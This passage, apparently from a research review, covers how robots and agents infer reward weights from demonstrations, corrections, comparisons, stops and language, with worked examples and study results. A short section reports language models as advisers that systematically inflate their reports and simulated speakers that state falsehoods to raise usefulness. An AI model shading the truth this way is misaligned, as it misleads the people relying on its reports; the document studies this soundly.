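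Without any randomness, the learner needs more environments, but perhaps not many. Amin and Singh let an experimenter design them freely. The experimenter first finds the best and worst situations with a knockout tournament that tests many pairs at once. For each remaining situation, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations and of the precision required. For 100 situations and an error of 1%, about 20 environments would be enough.

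Nobody can redesign a kitchen that freely. In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh let the experimenter only move walls on a 10 × 10 grid, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With the best single maze and the best settings they could find, the largest error in any cell's reward was more than 5.

The number of features also matters. All these results would be worse for a reward function that can depend on where an action leads. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a reward can fit unlimited demonstrations in one environment and still have any average value for actions whose outcomes differ in another. Describing the reward with a few shared features rules out most of these cases, provided the features are the right ones.

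### Choosing where to teach

Larian and colleagues used a simulated teacher, given the true reward weights, to test how much environments matter in practice. One task was a 6 × 6 grid with random features. The other was a grid with lava, where the weights were −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for touching lava, −2 for being next to it and −0.05 for each step. For each task they generated 50 environments and held out 10 to test the learner. They repeated the procedure ten times.

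Their algorithm first chooses the environments that together allow the largest number of different cuts, then chooses the feedback to give in them. They compared it with a teacher who gives the same number of pieces of feedback, chosen at random.

With careful selection, regret in the held-out environments was zero on the plain grid for all four channels, and near zero in the lava task. With random selection, it was substantially higher for every channel on the plain grid, and some regret remained throughout the lava task. So the choice of situations mattered more than the choice of channel, at least for a teacher who knows exactly what the learner needs to see. The channels did differ in how many environments the algorithm had to use:

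| Channel | Environments used, plain grid | Environments used, lava |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 12.0 |

Demonstrations needed the fewest in both tasks. Stops needed by far the most in the lava task, but fewer than corrections or comparisons on the plain grid. Across one set of 50 lava environments, the average regret was 0.188 after stops and zero after each of the other channels.

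Yet when the teacher chose feedback at random, stops beat comparisons in the lava task. A stop tends to come just before the robot enters lava, and lava has by far the largest weight in the reward. Two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava, so most comparisons were about something trivial. The proposition that comparisons are stronger still holds, because it assumes a teacher who eventually makes every comparison. For an owner with time for only a few responses, it may matter more that the robot's mistakes prompt feedback on what is important, without the owner having to look for it.

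### What a description could add

Larian and colleagues leave language out of their analysis. Jeon and colleagues include it, and in their rug example the instruction "Avoid the rug" narrows down the reward weights about as much as a correction does.

A description can also restrict the weights directly. "It's bad to be near the laptop" means that the closeness weight is negative, which removes half the disc. This is a weak restriction, and in the coffee example it adds nothing to a demonstration of the detour. But its effect doesn't depend on the scene, so the owner can say it even in a room with no laptop, where demonstrations, corrections and comparisons can't reveal that weight. With four features, saying whether each is good or bad leaves a sixteenth of the volume.

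A more exact description would narrow the reward further. If the owner says that one unit of closeness to the laptop is as bad as three extra units of path, this fixes one weight relative to another, and in the example with two features it settles the whole reward apart from its scale. Similarly, Wilde and colleagues find that a plain choice between trajectories gives an inequality, whereas a slider set somewhere between the extremes gives an equation. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) allows for both, since its definition of feedback includes any statement that limits the true reward to some set. One of its examples is that a single step is worth 80% of a whole trajectory.

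Volume is a poor measure of how much such exact statements narrow down the reward. With four features, one equation leaves a three-dimensional slice of the ball, which has zero volume even though most of the ambiguity remains. Brown and Niekum found this flaw in an earlier teaching method that used volume. If a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same situation, the volume falls to zero and the method stops too soon. A fair comparison with language would need another measure, such as regret in new environments or the greatest distance between any two lists of weights that are still possible. Jeon and colleagues also report both of these.

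The advantage of descriptions also depends on how the learner interprets them. If it takes a sentence to mean the set of trajectories that fit it, as in the model used by Jeon and colleagues, then in a room without a laptop every trajectory fits "Keep away from the laptop", and the learner finds out nothing about the closeness weight. To benefit, it must treat the sentence as a claim about the weight itself. It must also have closeness to the laptop among its features and know that the owner means that feature.

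## How does a sentence become evidence about a reward?

The simplest way to treat a sentence as a claim about the reward weights is to identify what it refers to and how pleased the speaker sounds. More elaborate methods add assumptions about why the speaker chose those words. Each added assumption, if correct, lets the learner infer more from the same sentence.

### Tone and topic

Sumers and colleagues built the simple version for the chat messages in their object-collecting game. An off-the-shelf program scores the tone of each message on a scale that they stretch to run from −30 to 30. A classifier then decides whether the message is evaluative, imperative or descriptive, and this determines which features it concerns:

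- "Good job" concerns whatever the robot has just done, so its features are those of the objects the robot collected.
- "Top left would have been better" concerns the objects in the top left corner, which the robot didn't collect.
- "Yellow is bad" concerns yellow, wherever it occurs.

The learner then assumes that

tone = w·f + noise

where f lists the features concerned, scaled to add up to 1. It starts with a guess of zero for every weight and applies Bayesian linear regression, which shifts the weights to account for the tone and shifts the most uncertain ones furthest.

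Suppose the only features are pink, blue and yellow. "I think Yellow is bad" has a tone of −16 and, with the settings from the experiment, takes the yellow weight from 0 to −15.7. If the robot instead collects three pink objects and a yellow one, and the teacher responds with praise that has a tone of +17, pink goes to 19.8 and yellow to 6.6, because the learner can't tell which colour the praise was for. But if the teacher has already said that yellow is bad, the same praise takes pink to 26.9 and leaves yellow at −15.5. "Top left would have been better", also with a tone of +17, raises pink and blue to 16.3 each if that corner holds two pink objects and two blue ones. The true values in the game lie between −10 and 10, so these estimates are too large, but only their relative sizes affect what the robot collects.

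This "literal" learner treats tone as an accurate measure of reward, so a teacher who says "good job" to cheer up a beginner after a poor round will mislead it. It also learns nothing from a message like "pink circles", which has no tone, although a human player would understand it.

Sumers and colleagues therefore added two rules about how people talk and called the result the "pragmatic" learner. The learner treats a neutral-sounding message as positive, with a tone of +15. After each message, it also lowers the weight of every feature the message left out, assuming that teachers mention what matters. A third learner, a small neural network, had no such rules and learned the link between messages and weights from recorded games.

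The recordings came from 104 pairs of people who played ten rounds each. Praise and criticism were the most common messages overall, but teachers started with descriptions, moved to praise as their learners improved, and went back to descriptions when the learners struggled with a hard sixth level. Another 148 people then taught one of the three programs live. The scores are percentages of the best possible score, averaged over the ten rounds.

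| Learner | Score with live teachers |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic program came close to human performance with less information, because the human learners saw their score after every round and the programs did not. But the human average includes pairs in which the learner ignored the teacher or the teacher misunderstood the game. Two crude rules about conversation account for the entire gap between the literal and pragmatic programs, which is about eight points and statistically significant.

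To compare the kinds of feedback, the researchers gave the programs messages of only one kind, drawn at random from the human games, and then tested the programs on 100 new levels. The pragmatic program scored 58.2 after descriptions, 50.4 after praise and criticism, and 31.7 after imperatives, compared with 52.5 after a mix of all kinds. The two rules helped most with descriptions.

The low score for imperatives is probably partly due to the method. The program treats "Top left would have been better" as approval of every object in that corner, including any the teacher would have wanted the robot to skip. A learner that treated the remark as a comparison between two corners might have done better. Whether instructions are generally less informative than descriptions depends instead on how many situations the learner will face.

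### Considering what the speaker could have said

A weakness of the rule about unmentioned features is that it lowers a colour's weight by the same amount whether the teacher left it out because it doesn't matter or because there was no short way to mention it. The Rational Speech Acts model, which Noah Goodman and Michael Frank described in 2016, replaces such rules with a calculation. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes the model as Bayesian inference about how the other person produces their words, starting from the words' literal meanings.

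The model has three layers. At the bottom is an imaginary literal listener, who knows only which sentences are true of which wishes:

L₀(wish | sentence) ∝ P(wish) if the sentence is true of the wish, and 0 otherwise

The speaker chooses a sentence that would lead this listener to the right wish, but also dislikes effort:

S₁(sentence | wish) ∝ exp(β × log L₀(wish | sentence) − cost of the sentence)

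The pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker:

L₁(wish | sentence) ∝ S₁(sentence | wish) × P(wish)

Here β measures how reliably the speaker picks the most informative sentence. The cost term represents the effort of producing the sentence. It comes from the version in *PleaSQLarify* (2026), a system for querying databases in plain language.

Suppose a phone is on the table with the laptop. The owner wants the robot to keep coffee away from either the laptop only or both devices, and the robot considers these equally likely. The owner can say "Keep away from the laptop" or "Keep away from the electronics". The first sentence is true of both wishes, so the literal listener still assigns each a probability of 0.5, while the second is true only if the owner wants coffee kept away from the phone too.

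With β = 1 and no costs, an owner who cares only about the laptop always says "laptop". An owner who cares about both devices says "laptop" a third of the time and "electronics" two-thirds of the time, because a literal listener would give the right wish a probability of 0.5 after "laptop" and 1 after "electronics". A pragmatic listener who hears "Keep away from the laptop" therefore puts the probability that the phone doesn't matter at 1 ÷ (1 + ⅓), or 0.75. With a more careful speaker, at β = 3, the probability rises to 0.9. If β stays at 1 but "electronics" has a cost of 1, it falls to 0.63, since the owner may have said "laptop" to save effort.

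In both the Rational Speech Acts model and the model by Jeon and colleagues, a speaker chooses among sentences. Jeon and colleagues' speaker values a sentence by the reward of the routes that fit it, while the Rational Speech Acts speaker values it by what the listener will believe. If the phone is in another room, a learner using Jeon and colleagues' model finds out nothing about whether the phone matters, but a Rational Speech Acts listener still concludes that it probably doesn't.

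The calculation requires a list of possible sentences and a judgement about which wishes each one fits. This is manageable for two sentences about coffee. When a person can say anything, nobody can list the options they had in mind, which is also the problem with the choice set for demonstrations.

### A request for one flight

People often talk to a machine to get something done rather than to explain their tastes. Someone who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" wants a ticket. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) argue that the request also reveals a general preference, because the person named the airline when they could have called the same flight "the expensive one".

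Most work with Rational Speech Acts, they point out, considers only whether the listener picks the right object or action in the present situation. Their speaker has two aims, to get the right flight now and to describe preferences that will also be useful later:

P(sentence | weights) = α × P(sentence | weights, present flights) + (1 − α) × P(sentence | weights)

The number α measures how short-sighted the speaker is. In the part multiplied by α, the speaker finds the best flight on offer and picks words that would lead a listener to book it. In the other part, the speaker describes the weights regardless of which flights are on offer. Lin and colleagues set α at 0.5.

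Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive of three. A user who likes JetBlue and a user who likes expensive flights would both want it, and either could request it equally well as "the JetBlue one" or "the expensive one". The booking part therefore gives "the JetBlue one" a probability of 0.5 for both users. Suppose also that, when describing their tastes, the JetBlue fan would mention JetBlue 90% of the time and the other user 10% of the time. With α at 0.5, the overall probability of "the JetBlue one" is 0.7 for the JetBlue fan and 0.3 for the other user. The learner's belief that the user likes JetBlue then rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A learner that considered only which flight the user wanted would stay at 0.5.

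Lin and colleagues paired online workers in a flight-booking game. One played a user with randomly assigned weights on eight features, including airline, price and number of stops, and the other played the assistant. In each of six rounds, both players saw three new flights, and the assistant either guessed which one the user preferred or asked for a description. A right guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20, which gave users a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages, ranging from "i like the flight that is $64", which is useless for any other booking, to long lists of likes and dislikes.

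The learners read the messages from 91 games. After each round, they chose one of three flights in each of 1,000 new random sets. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Learner | Best flight chosen in new sets |
|---|---|
| Uses only the flight that the message refers to | 52.8% |
| Uses only the message as a description | 57.8% |
| Uses both | 59.1% |
| Uses whichever of the two works better in each round, chosen with hindsight | 62.9% |
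| Knows three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest | 60.2% |

Using both sources works better than using either alone, but the gain over descriptions alone is only 1.3 percentage points. Considering what else the speaker could have said mattered more. Two variants that inferred the weights directly from the message, without calculating how likely the speaker was to choose those words over others, scored 53.6% and 52.7%.

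The users never clicked on a flight, so the program had to work out from the message which one they meant. It was right only 74% of the time, and a click would have removed these errors. The first two rows therefore don't show that describing a preference is better than choosing a flight. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds in which the program was wrong, the combined learner's lead over the description-only learner rose to six points after six messages.

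Early in a game, descriptions were more useful than flight choices, because people mention their strongest preferences first. People then tend to repeat those preferences, whereas each newly chosen flight provides some evidence about all eight features.

These figures slightly overstate how well the learners do, because the 91 test games were the highest-scoring ones, in which the players had understood each other best. But because the weights were random, the learners could not assume before the first message that a customer probably likes cheap flights, as a real assistant could.

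The remaining ambiguity is hard to remove. A user who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may just be pointing at the only cheap JetBlue flight available. The learner with hindsight in the table shows that a program could gain almost four points by telling such cases apart. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting α to the message or the user but leave that to future work.

### Language models as the link between words and features

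Each of these systems needs a way to connect words to features. Sumers and colleagues wrote lists of synonyms, so that "magenta" and "purple" counted as pink. Lin and colleagues trained their models on messages from the booking game. Using either method in a kitchen would require new lists or new training messages. A large language model already connects "construction zone" with traffic cones, so recent systems use one to interpret the words.

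They differ in what they ask of it. *Where and What* (2026), a method for recommending products in conversation, keeps the structure of the earlier models. It compares how likely the user's remarks would be if they liked an item with how likely they would be if they disliked it. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, instead have a language model estimate the change in the weights directly. Their system learns from a physical correction and a spoken remark made at the same time, such as a turn of the steering wheel and "Stay away from the cones!" It goes through these steps:

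1. The robot calculates how the person's push or turn changed each feature of its planned trajectory. Swerving round a cone might increase the distance to the cone, worsen the car's position in its lane and bring it closer to a puddle.
2. A language model receives the remark and these changes, and marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant.
3. A further request to the model, which now includes the current weights, returns a suggested shift for every weight and a confidence between 0 and 1.
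4. The robot treats each suggested shift as a noisy measurement of the gap between the person's weight and its own. Low confidence means a lot of noise.
5. It updates every weight by a formula that combines the remark with the physical correction.

The formula is

new weight = old weight + (σ² × change in feature + suggested shift) ÷ (Λσ² + 1)

where σ² is the noise in the language model's suggestion, and Λ says how firmly the robot holds on to the old weight. For relevant features, Λ is about 1. For irrelevant ones, it is about a million, so those weights hardly move.

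Suppose the swerve increased the cone feature by 0.4 and the language model suggests raising that feature's weight by 2. At a confidence of 0.9, σ² is about 0.01 and the weight rises by 1.98, almost the full 2. At 0.5, σ² is about 1 and the weight rises by 1.2. At 0.1, σ² is about 80 and the weight rises by only 0.42, close to the 0.4 that the swerve alone would produce.

The appendix caps each shift suggested by language at five times the change that the physical correction made to that feature. If the person's swerve left the distance to other cars unchanged, nothing they say about cars can affect the weight on that distance. The cap keeps the system stable, but it removes the main advantage of descriptions, which is that people can talk about things that aren't in front of them.

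### What the words added to the pushes

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the system with a simulated driver who steered away from cones and made one of six remarks, from "Be careful." to "Steer clear of the cone." The error is the mean squared difference between the learned and true weight vectors, after rescaling both to the same length. All figures are for four interventions.

| Driving scene | Physical correction only | Correction, with language marking the relevant features | Full system |
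|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

According to the abstract, the system cuts the error by over 70%. This holds for the two simplest scenes, but the reduction is only 23% and 35% in the scenes with other cars, and averages 54% across all four. In a separate test with a simulated robot arm, it was 56%. The gains are probably smaller in the scenes with other cars because the driver's six remarks were all about cones, while the largest true weight in those scenes is on keeping away from other cars (50, compared with 40 for cones).

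Vague remarks reduced the error, though less than specific ones did. The average error across the scenes was 0.51 with no language, 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone." The language model can interpret "Be careful" because its input also identifies the features that the swerve changed.

For the same reason, the "language only" variant in these experiments still uses information from the push. It leaves the physical correction out of the formula, but the language model receives the feature changes. In simulation, it did about as well as the full system, with an error of 0.043 compared with 0.044 on the robot arm. When Abi Nader and colleagues also withheld the feature changes, the error rose considerably and the model failed on remarks such as "Careful!" So the experiments show that language is valuable for interpreting a push, but they don't measure how well language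 would do without one. *Masked IRL* (2025), which pairs sentences with demonstrations, similarly treats language as too ambiguous to convey a preference by itself.

In a study with 15 non-experts using a steering wheel, the full system had significantly lower error than both the physical-only and the "language only" variants. These real drivers were harder to understand than the simulated one. Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to none of the six features, so the system had to rely on the physical correction. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", which the language model interpreted correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coins.

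Participants also ranked the full system first and found it easier to understand than the physical-only one, though not significantly easier to use. An earlier pilot with 12 expert users of the robot arm found little difference between the full system and the "language only" variant, perhaps because experts know which words correspond to features.

### How good are language models at inferring preferences?

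*QuickLAP* relies on the language model's suggested shifts being right on average and its confidence being meaningful. Abi Nader and colleagues state this assumption but don't test it separately. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may well do better, but several recent tests suggest that an interpreter can understand a sentence and still supply poor numbers.

Inferring a preference usually means combining evidence over several turns. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) adapted a game about choosing flights to measure how well language models do this. The models saw which flight a simulated user chose in each of five rounds, and had to predict the user's choices among new flights. An exact Bayesian calculation reached 81% accuracy, the best of eight language models reached 58%, and people reached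 47%. Most of the models hardly improved after the first round.

Training helped. A small model reached 76% when trained to copy the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones, and 61% when trained on the users' actual choices. Presumably the model can learn from the guesses how confident to be at each stage, which it can't learn from the users' choices.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained in these two ways. The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on users' choices. The internal states of the model trained on users' choices contained more information about the user's preferences than the model used in its recommendations.

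Both studies used choices rather than speech as evidence, and the models they tested are old. Newer results point to a similar weakness, though reasoning reduces it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that language models that answer immediately fail to update probabilities accurately even in simple problems. Reasoning first improved all the models tested on a game of twenty questions, and one stayed mostly consistent over ten updates. *BayesBench* (2026) tests models over whole conversations, including product recommendation and medical triage. The models could often identify the hidden facts about a user, but did not reliably use them to make well-calibrated predictions. This favours an approach like that of *QuickLAP*, where the language model interprets the remark and a formula does the updating.

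That division doesn't help if the language model's numbers depend on how the program requests them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, written descriptions of what somebody wanted in a flight, flat or hotel room. They then asked for the same information in two ways: how much the person would pay for a single item, and how much the price of one of two offers would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. If a model estimates that the person would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, it should also estimate that the second flight must be $100 cheaper to be equally attractive.

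Depending on the model, the two methods' answers differed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, even after averaging 15 answers to each question. No single set of values could account for a model's answers. The best-fitting set was off by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and flats, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

Most of these disagreements would not change a decision. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. Weight error and regret differ here too, because an interpreter can be wrong about how much a feature matters and still choose the right flight. But *QuickLAP* uses the sizes of the suggested shifts, so errors of this kind would directly affect its weights.

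Ford and colleagues tested consistency, not accuracy, so their results don't show which of two conflicting answers is closer to what the person wanted. What people say they would pay also varies with the wording of the question, perhaps by as much. To find out, Ford and colleagues suggest asking the people who wrote the descriptions the same questions.

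## Is it better to tell an agent what to do or what matters?

An instruction tells an agent what to do in one choice, while a description of what matters can also help it with later choices. Which one is more useful should therefore depend on how many choices the agent will make before anyone speaks to it again. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) model this idea in *How to talk so AI will learn* and test it on people giving advice about mushrooms.

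### One patch of mushrooms

A tourist comes to a patch with three different mushrooms and picks one. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1 and a solid texture adds nothing. The best of the nine kinds is a spotted green mushroom, worth 3, and the worst is a striped blue one, worth −3. Only the guide knows these values.

The guide can say one thing, either an instruction or a description. An instruction names a kind of mushroom to take. A literal-minded tourist takes that kind if it is available and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "Blue is worth −2". The tourist then treats the other features as worth zero and chooses by the exponential rule, with β = 3.

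In the Rational Speech Acts model, the speaker wants the listener to believe the right thing. This guide wants the tourist to pick good mushrooms:

utility = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in unknown patches

The horizon, H, is the number of mushrooms the tourist will pick based on this one remark, starting with one from the patch in view. When H = 1, only that patch matters. When H = 4, it gets a quarter of the weight, and patches the guide can't see get the rest. The fraction 1/H works much like α, the measure of short-sightedness in the flight-booking model.

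Suppose the patch holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3).

| What the guide says | This patch (H = 1) | Unknown patches | Utility at H = 2 | Utility at H = 4 | Utility at H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
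| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 |

With the instruction, the tourist picks the best mushroom in this patch every time. But only a third of patches have a spotted red mushroom, and in the others the tourist has to guess. "Green is worth 2" is useless here because this patch has no green mushrooms, yet it is the most valuable thing to know about patches in general. Of these four remarks, the instruction is best at H = 1, the one about blue from H = 2 to H = 4, and the one about green from H = 5. Sumers and colleagues found the same progression from spotted red to blue to green in their own example patch.

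Across all 84 possible patches, a guide who can only give instructions achieves the highest possible average at H = 1, which is 1.75. Descriptions come close, because one feature is often enough to identify the best of three mushrooms. In larger patches, one feature is often not enough, so instructions have a clearer advantage. At long horizons, descriptions do better. Even the best long-run instruction, "Take spotted green mushrooms", yields an average of only 0.75 in an unknown patch. In similar simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), guides who could use either form gave only descriptions when H was above 2.

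This may also be why imperative messages were so rare in the object-collecting game, where the learner always had more levels to play.

### Guessing how far ahead the speaker is thinking

A pragmatic listener needs to know H to infer the mushrooms' values from a remark. If the guide is thinking only of this patch, "Take the spotted red one" means that spotted red is better than solid red and striped blue. If the guide is thinking of ten patches, the same words suggest that spotted red mushrooms are worth looking for everywhere, so red itself is probably good. A tourist who drew that conclusion might later choose a solid red mushroom, worth 0, over a striped green one, worth 1.

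In the reward-design simulations, the guide had a horizon of 1, and listeners assumed a horizon of anywhere from 1 to 10. Those who assumed too long a horizon generalised too far and did worse than the literal listener.

Sumers and colleagues' remedy is to treat H as one more unknown:

P(values | remark, patch) ∝ P(values) × sum over H of [P(H) × P(remark | values, patch, H)]

The form of a remark is a clue to the guide's horizon, H, because guides with short horizons tend to give instructions and guides with long ones tend to describe. Suppose guides with H = 1 give instructions 80% of the time, guides with H = 4 do so 20% of the time, and both are equally common. After an instruction, the listener puts the probability of H = 1 at 0.8, so it gives the narrow reading four times as much weight as the broad one. After a description, the odds are reversed and the listener generalises more freely.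 The listener weighs both readings because it doesn't know H, and in simulation it does better using the true horizon when that is available.

### What human guides said

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online, taught them the mushroom values and quizzed them. Each participant advised 28 tourists. Each itinerary had one visible patch followed by zero, one or three unknown ones, so H was 1, 2 or 4. Participants chose "the most helpful utterance" from drop-down menus containing nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never saw what the tourists did with their advice. After checks for attention and comprehension, 99 people and 2,772 utterances remained.

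People favoured instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at H = 2 and H = 4, and almost all of them used both. What they said changed a lot between H = 1 and H = 2, but the change between H = 2 and H = 4 was only just statistically significant. They apparently cared much more about whether the tourist was going on alone than about for how long.

The researchers then gave these utterances to several simulated listeners. Future reward is the average reward a listener earns over all 84 patches after hearing one utterance. For the last column, the listener also learned from experience by tasting 25 mushrooms in a row, and regret is the total over those 25.

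| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, told the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

One remark cut regret by about a fifth for the listener that inferred H. That listener also earned slightly more future reward than the one told the true H, probably because people didn't follow the model exactly and their words showed how they were actually thinking. The difference in reward is statistically significant but only 0.01, and the listener told the true H had lower regret, so it would be unwise to make much of either difference.

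The results for the two listeners with a fixed horizon are more surprising. Assuming that people are teaching for the long run is supposed to be the risky choice, yet here it worked better than assuming H = 1. Two-thirds of the tourists did have further patches to visit, which must have helped. The long-run assumption would suit a kitchen robot less well if its owner mostly gave immediate commands such as "Put that down".

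Some of the literal listener's regret also comes from obeying an instruction whenever it can, even after tasting something better. 57% of the instructions named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall. A listener that obeyed at first and then used its own experience might have less regret.

Sumers and colleagues chose the guide's β by trying ten values on the same utterances they used for the test. This could inflate the pragmatic listeners' scores, but the listener that infers H scores at least 0.91 for every β from 2 to 10.

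The most useful result for anyone building such a system is in an appendix, which compares inferring H with taking the words literally. Inferring H raised future reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. All the benefit came from treating instructions as evidence about what the speaker values. By these figures, a listener that inferred H for instructions and took descriptions literally would have scored about 0.97.

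### True or useful?

The pragmatic listener does badly on descriptions because it models the guide as indifferent to truth. In the patch above, "Spots are worth 2" is false but earns 0.99, compared with 0.77 for the true "Spots are worth 1", because the larger number makes the tourist surer of picking the spotted mushroom. At H = 2 the false remark has a utility of 0.81, higher than any true remark in the table.

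Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, had already found this in simulations with coloured shapes instead of mushrooms. A speaker who maximised the listener's reward in the present scene told the truth only 36% of the time. Its listeners earned 1.28 in that scene but averaged 0.52 across all scenes, slightly less than the 0.54 they would have earned from true statements picked at random. When the speaker considered all nine objects, it told the truth 53% of the time and the listeners' average across scenes rose to 0.95. A speaker who also made no errors always said, truthfully, that green was worth 2. Speakers thus exaggerate mostly when their horizon is short, which is also when they favour instructions.

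When the human guides gave descriptions, they almost always chose true ones, even where an exaggeration would have earned the tourist more. But the pragmatic listener allowed for false descriptions. When told that spots were worth 1, it still assigned a substantial probability to their being worth 2, and so lost information that the speaker had stated exactly.

The same group took up the problem in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023). There the speaker's utility is

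λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × truth

where usefulness is the reward the listener can expect, and truth is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. In one experiment people chose freely among 30 statements, and in another they decided whether to make a given statement or stay silent. In both, they weighed truth and usefulness together, and gave up some of one for enough of the other.

Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a co-author's documentation of the model, lists the values of λ that best fit the answers. λ was 0.55 with free choice, 0.35 when the experimenters encouraged truthfulness, and 0.85 when they encouraged usefulness. With silence as the alternative, it was 0.75.

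A λ of 0.55 leaves little room for exaggeration, even though it gives truth and usefulness nearly equal weight. In the patch above, raising the value of spots from 1 to 2 adds 0.21 to usefulness, and so 0.12 to the total, but switching from a true statement to a false one subtracts 0.90. A guide would lie only if the lie were far more useful than any true remark available, and usually some true remark would steer the listener toward the same choice. A learner that expects people to be truthful can therefore infer more from a description than the 2022 listener did, as Sumers and colleagues acknowledge.

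A language model playing the guide may balance honesty and helpfulness differently, which matters to researchers who use one as a simulated teacher. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, tested seven older models on the mushroom game. For free choice, λ ranged from 0.15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.68 for the chat version of LLaMA 2, and in several models it rose sharply when they reasoned before answering. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested language models as advisers whose interests differed from the user's. The models revealed nearly all their information but shifted their reports upwards by a constant amount that depended on how far the interests diverged, so a listener who knew that amount could subtract it.

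### How far the mushroom result goes

The experiment favoured descriptions more than ordinary life does. Participants picked them from a menu and could at any time open a panel showing the exact value of every feature. An owner who wants coffee kept away from a laptop has no such panel, and may find it much easier to say "Go round the left side" than to say how many centimetres of detour a safe laptop is worth. The listeners also knew what every word meant, so misunderstood words did not affect the results.

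The restriction to one utterance also matters, because a real guide could get the benefit of both forms by saying "Take the spotted red one, and look out for green later".

Some of the contrast also comes from how narrowly the model defines an instruction. It must name one of the nine kinds, which excludes "Always take a green one", even though a tourist who obeyed that command would do as well as one who heard that green is worth 2. Sumers and colleagues mention instructions at different levels of abstraction as future work. Longer horizons may favour general remarks over specific ones, and whether they are phrased as commands or statements may matter less.

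The task also involves no planning, because each pick is a single step that doesn't affect the next patch. In a task with many steps, an agent given a description has to work out the steps itself, so one that plans badly might need instructions even at a long horizon.

Recent work in richer settings offers only indirect evidence on this question. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) uses games in which a courier must collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. A written manual describes the characters and how they behave, and learning from such manuals helps the agent in games it has never seen. This supports the view that descriptions carry over to new situations and can help with planning. But unlike the mushroom guides, which describe what is worth having, the manuals describe how the world works, and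 the agent still gets its goal from elsewhere.

AI companies face the same choice on a larger scale when they write documents to govern their models' behaviour. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for its models, which says that rules are predictable and easy to check but "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgment can adapt to new ones. This resembles the argument for descriptions at long horizons, except that a company also wants to be able to check whether the model complied.

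*Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares two such documents. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the one that draws on people's stated reasons and general values. The models trained on the two documents scored about the same on benchmarks, though the one trained on the preferred document put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. The documents differ in too many ways for this comparison to test instructions against descriptions. A proper test would have the same teachers use both forms in a task with many steps, and vary how long the agent then works alone.

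## When does a demonstration show limited skill instead of preference?

The mushroom guides only had to pick a remark from a menu, but someone who demonstrates a task has to perform it, and may perform it badly. The demonstration then reflects both what the person wants and what they are able to do.

Suppose the robot's owner is person A from the coffee example, who subtracts 4 points if the route crosses the laptop. The joystick is awkward and A can't steer the arm around anything, so A demonstrates the short route, over the laptop. If the learner's model treats all three routes as possible, it calculates that A would choose the short one with probability 0.04, and that person B, who cares only about length, would choose it with probability 0.71. The probability it assigns to the owner being A then falls from 0.5 to 0.06. If the model treats only the short route as possible, that probability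 stays at 0.5, because both A and B would have demonstrated that route.

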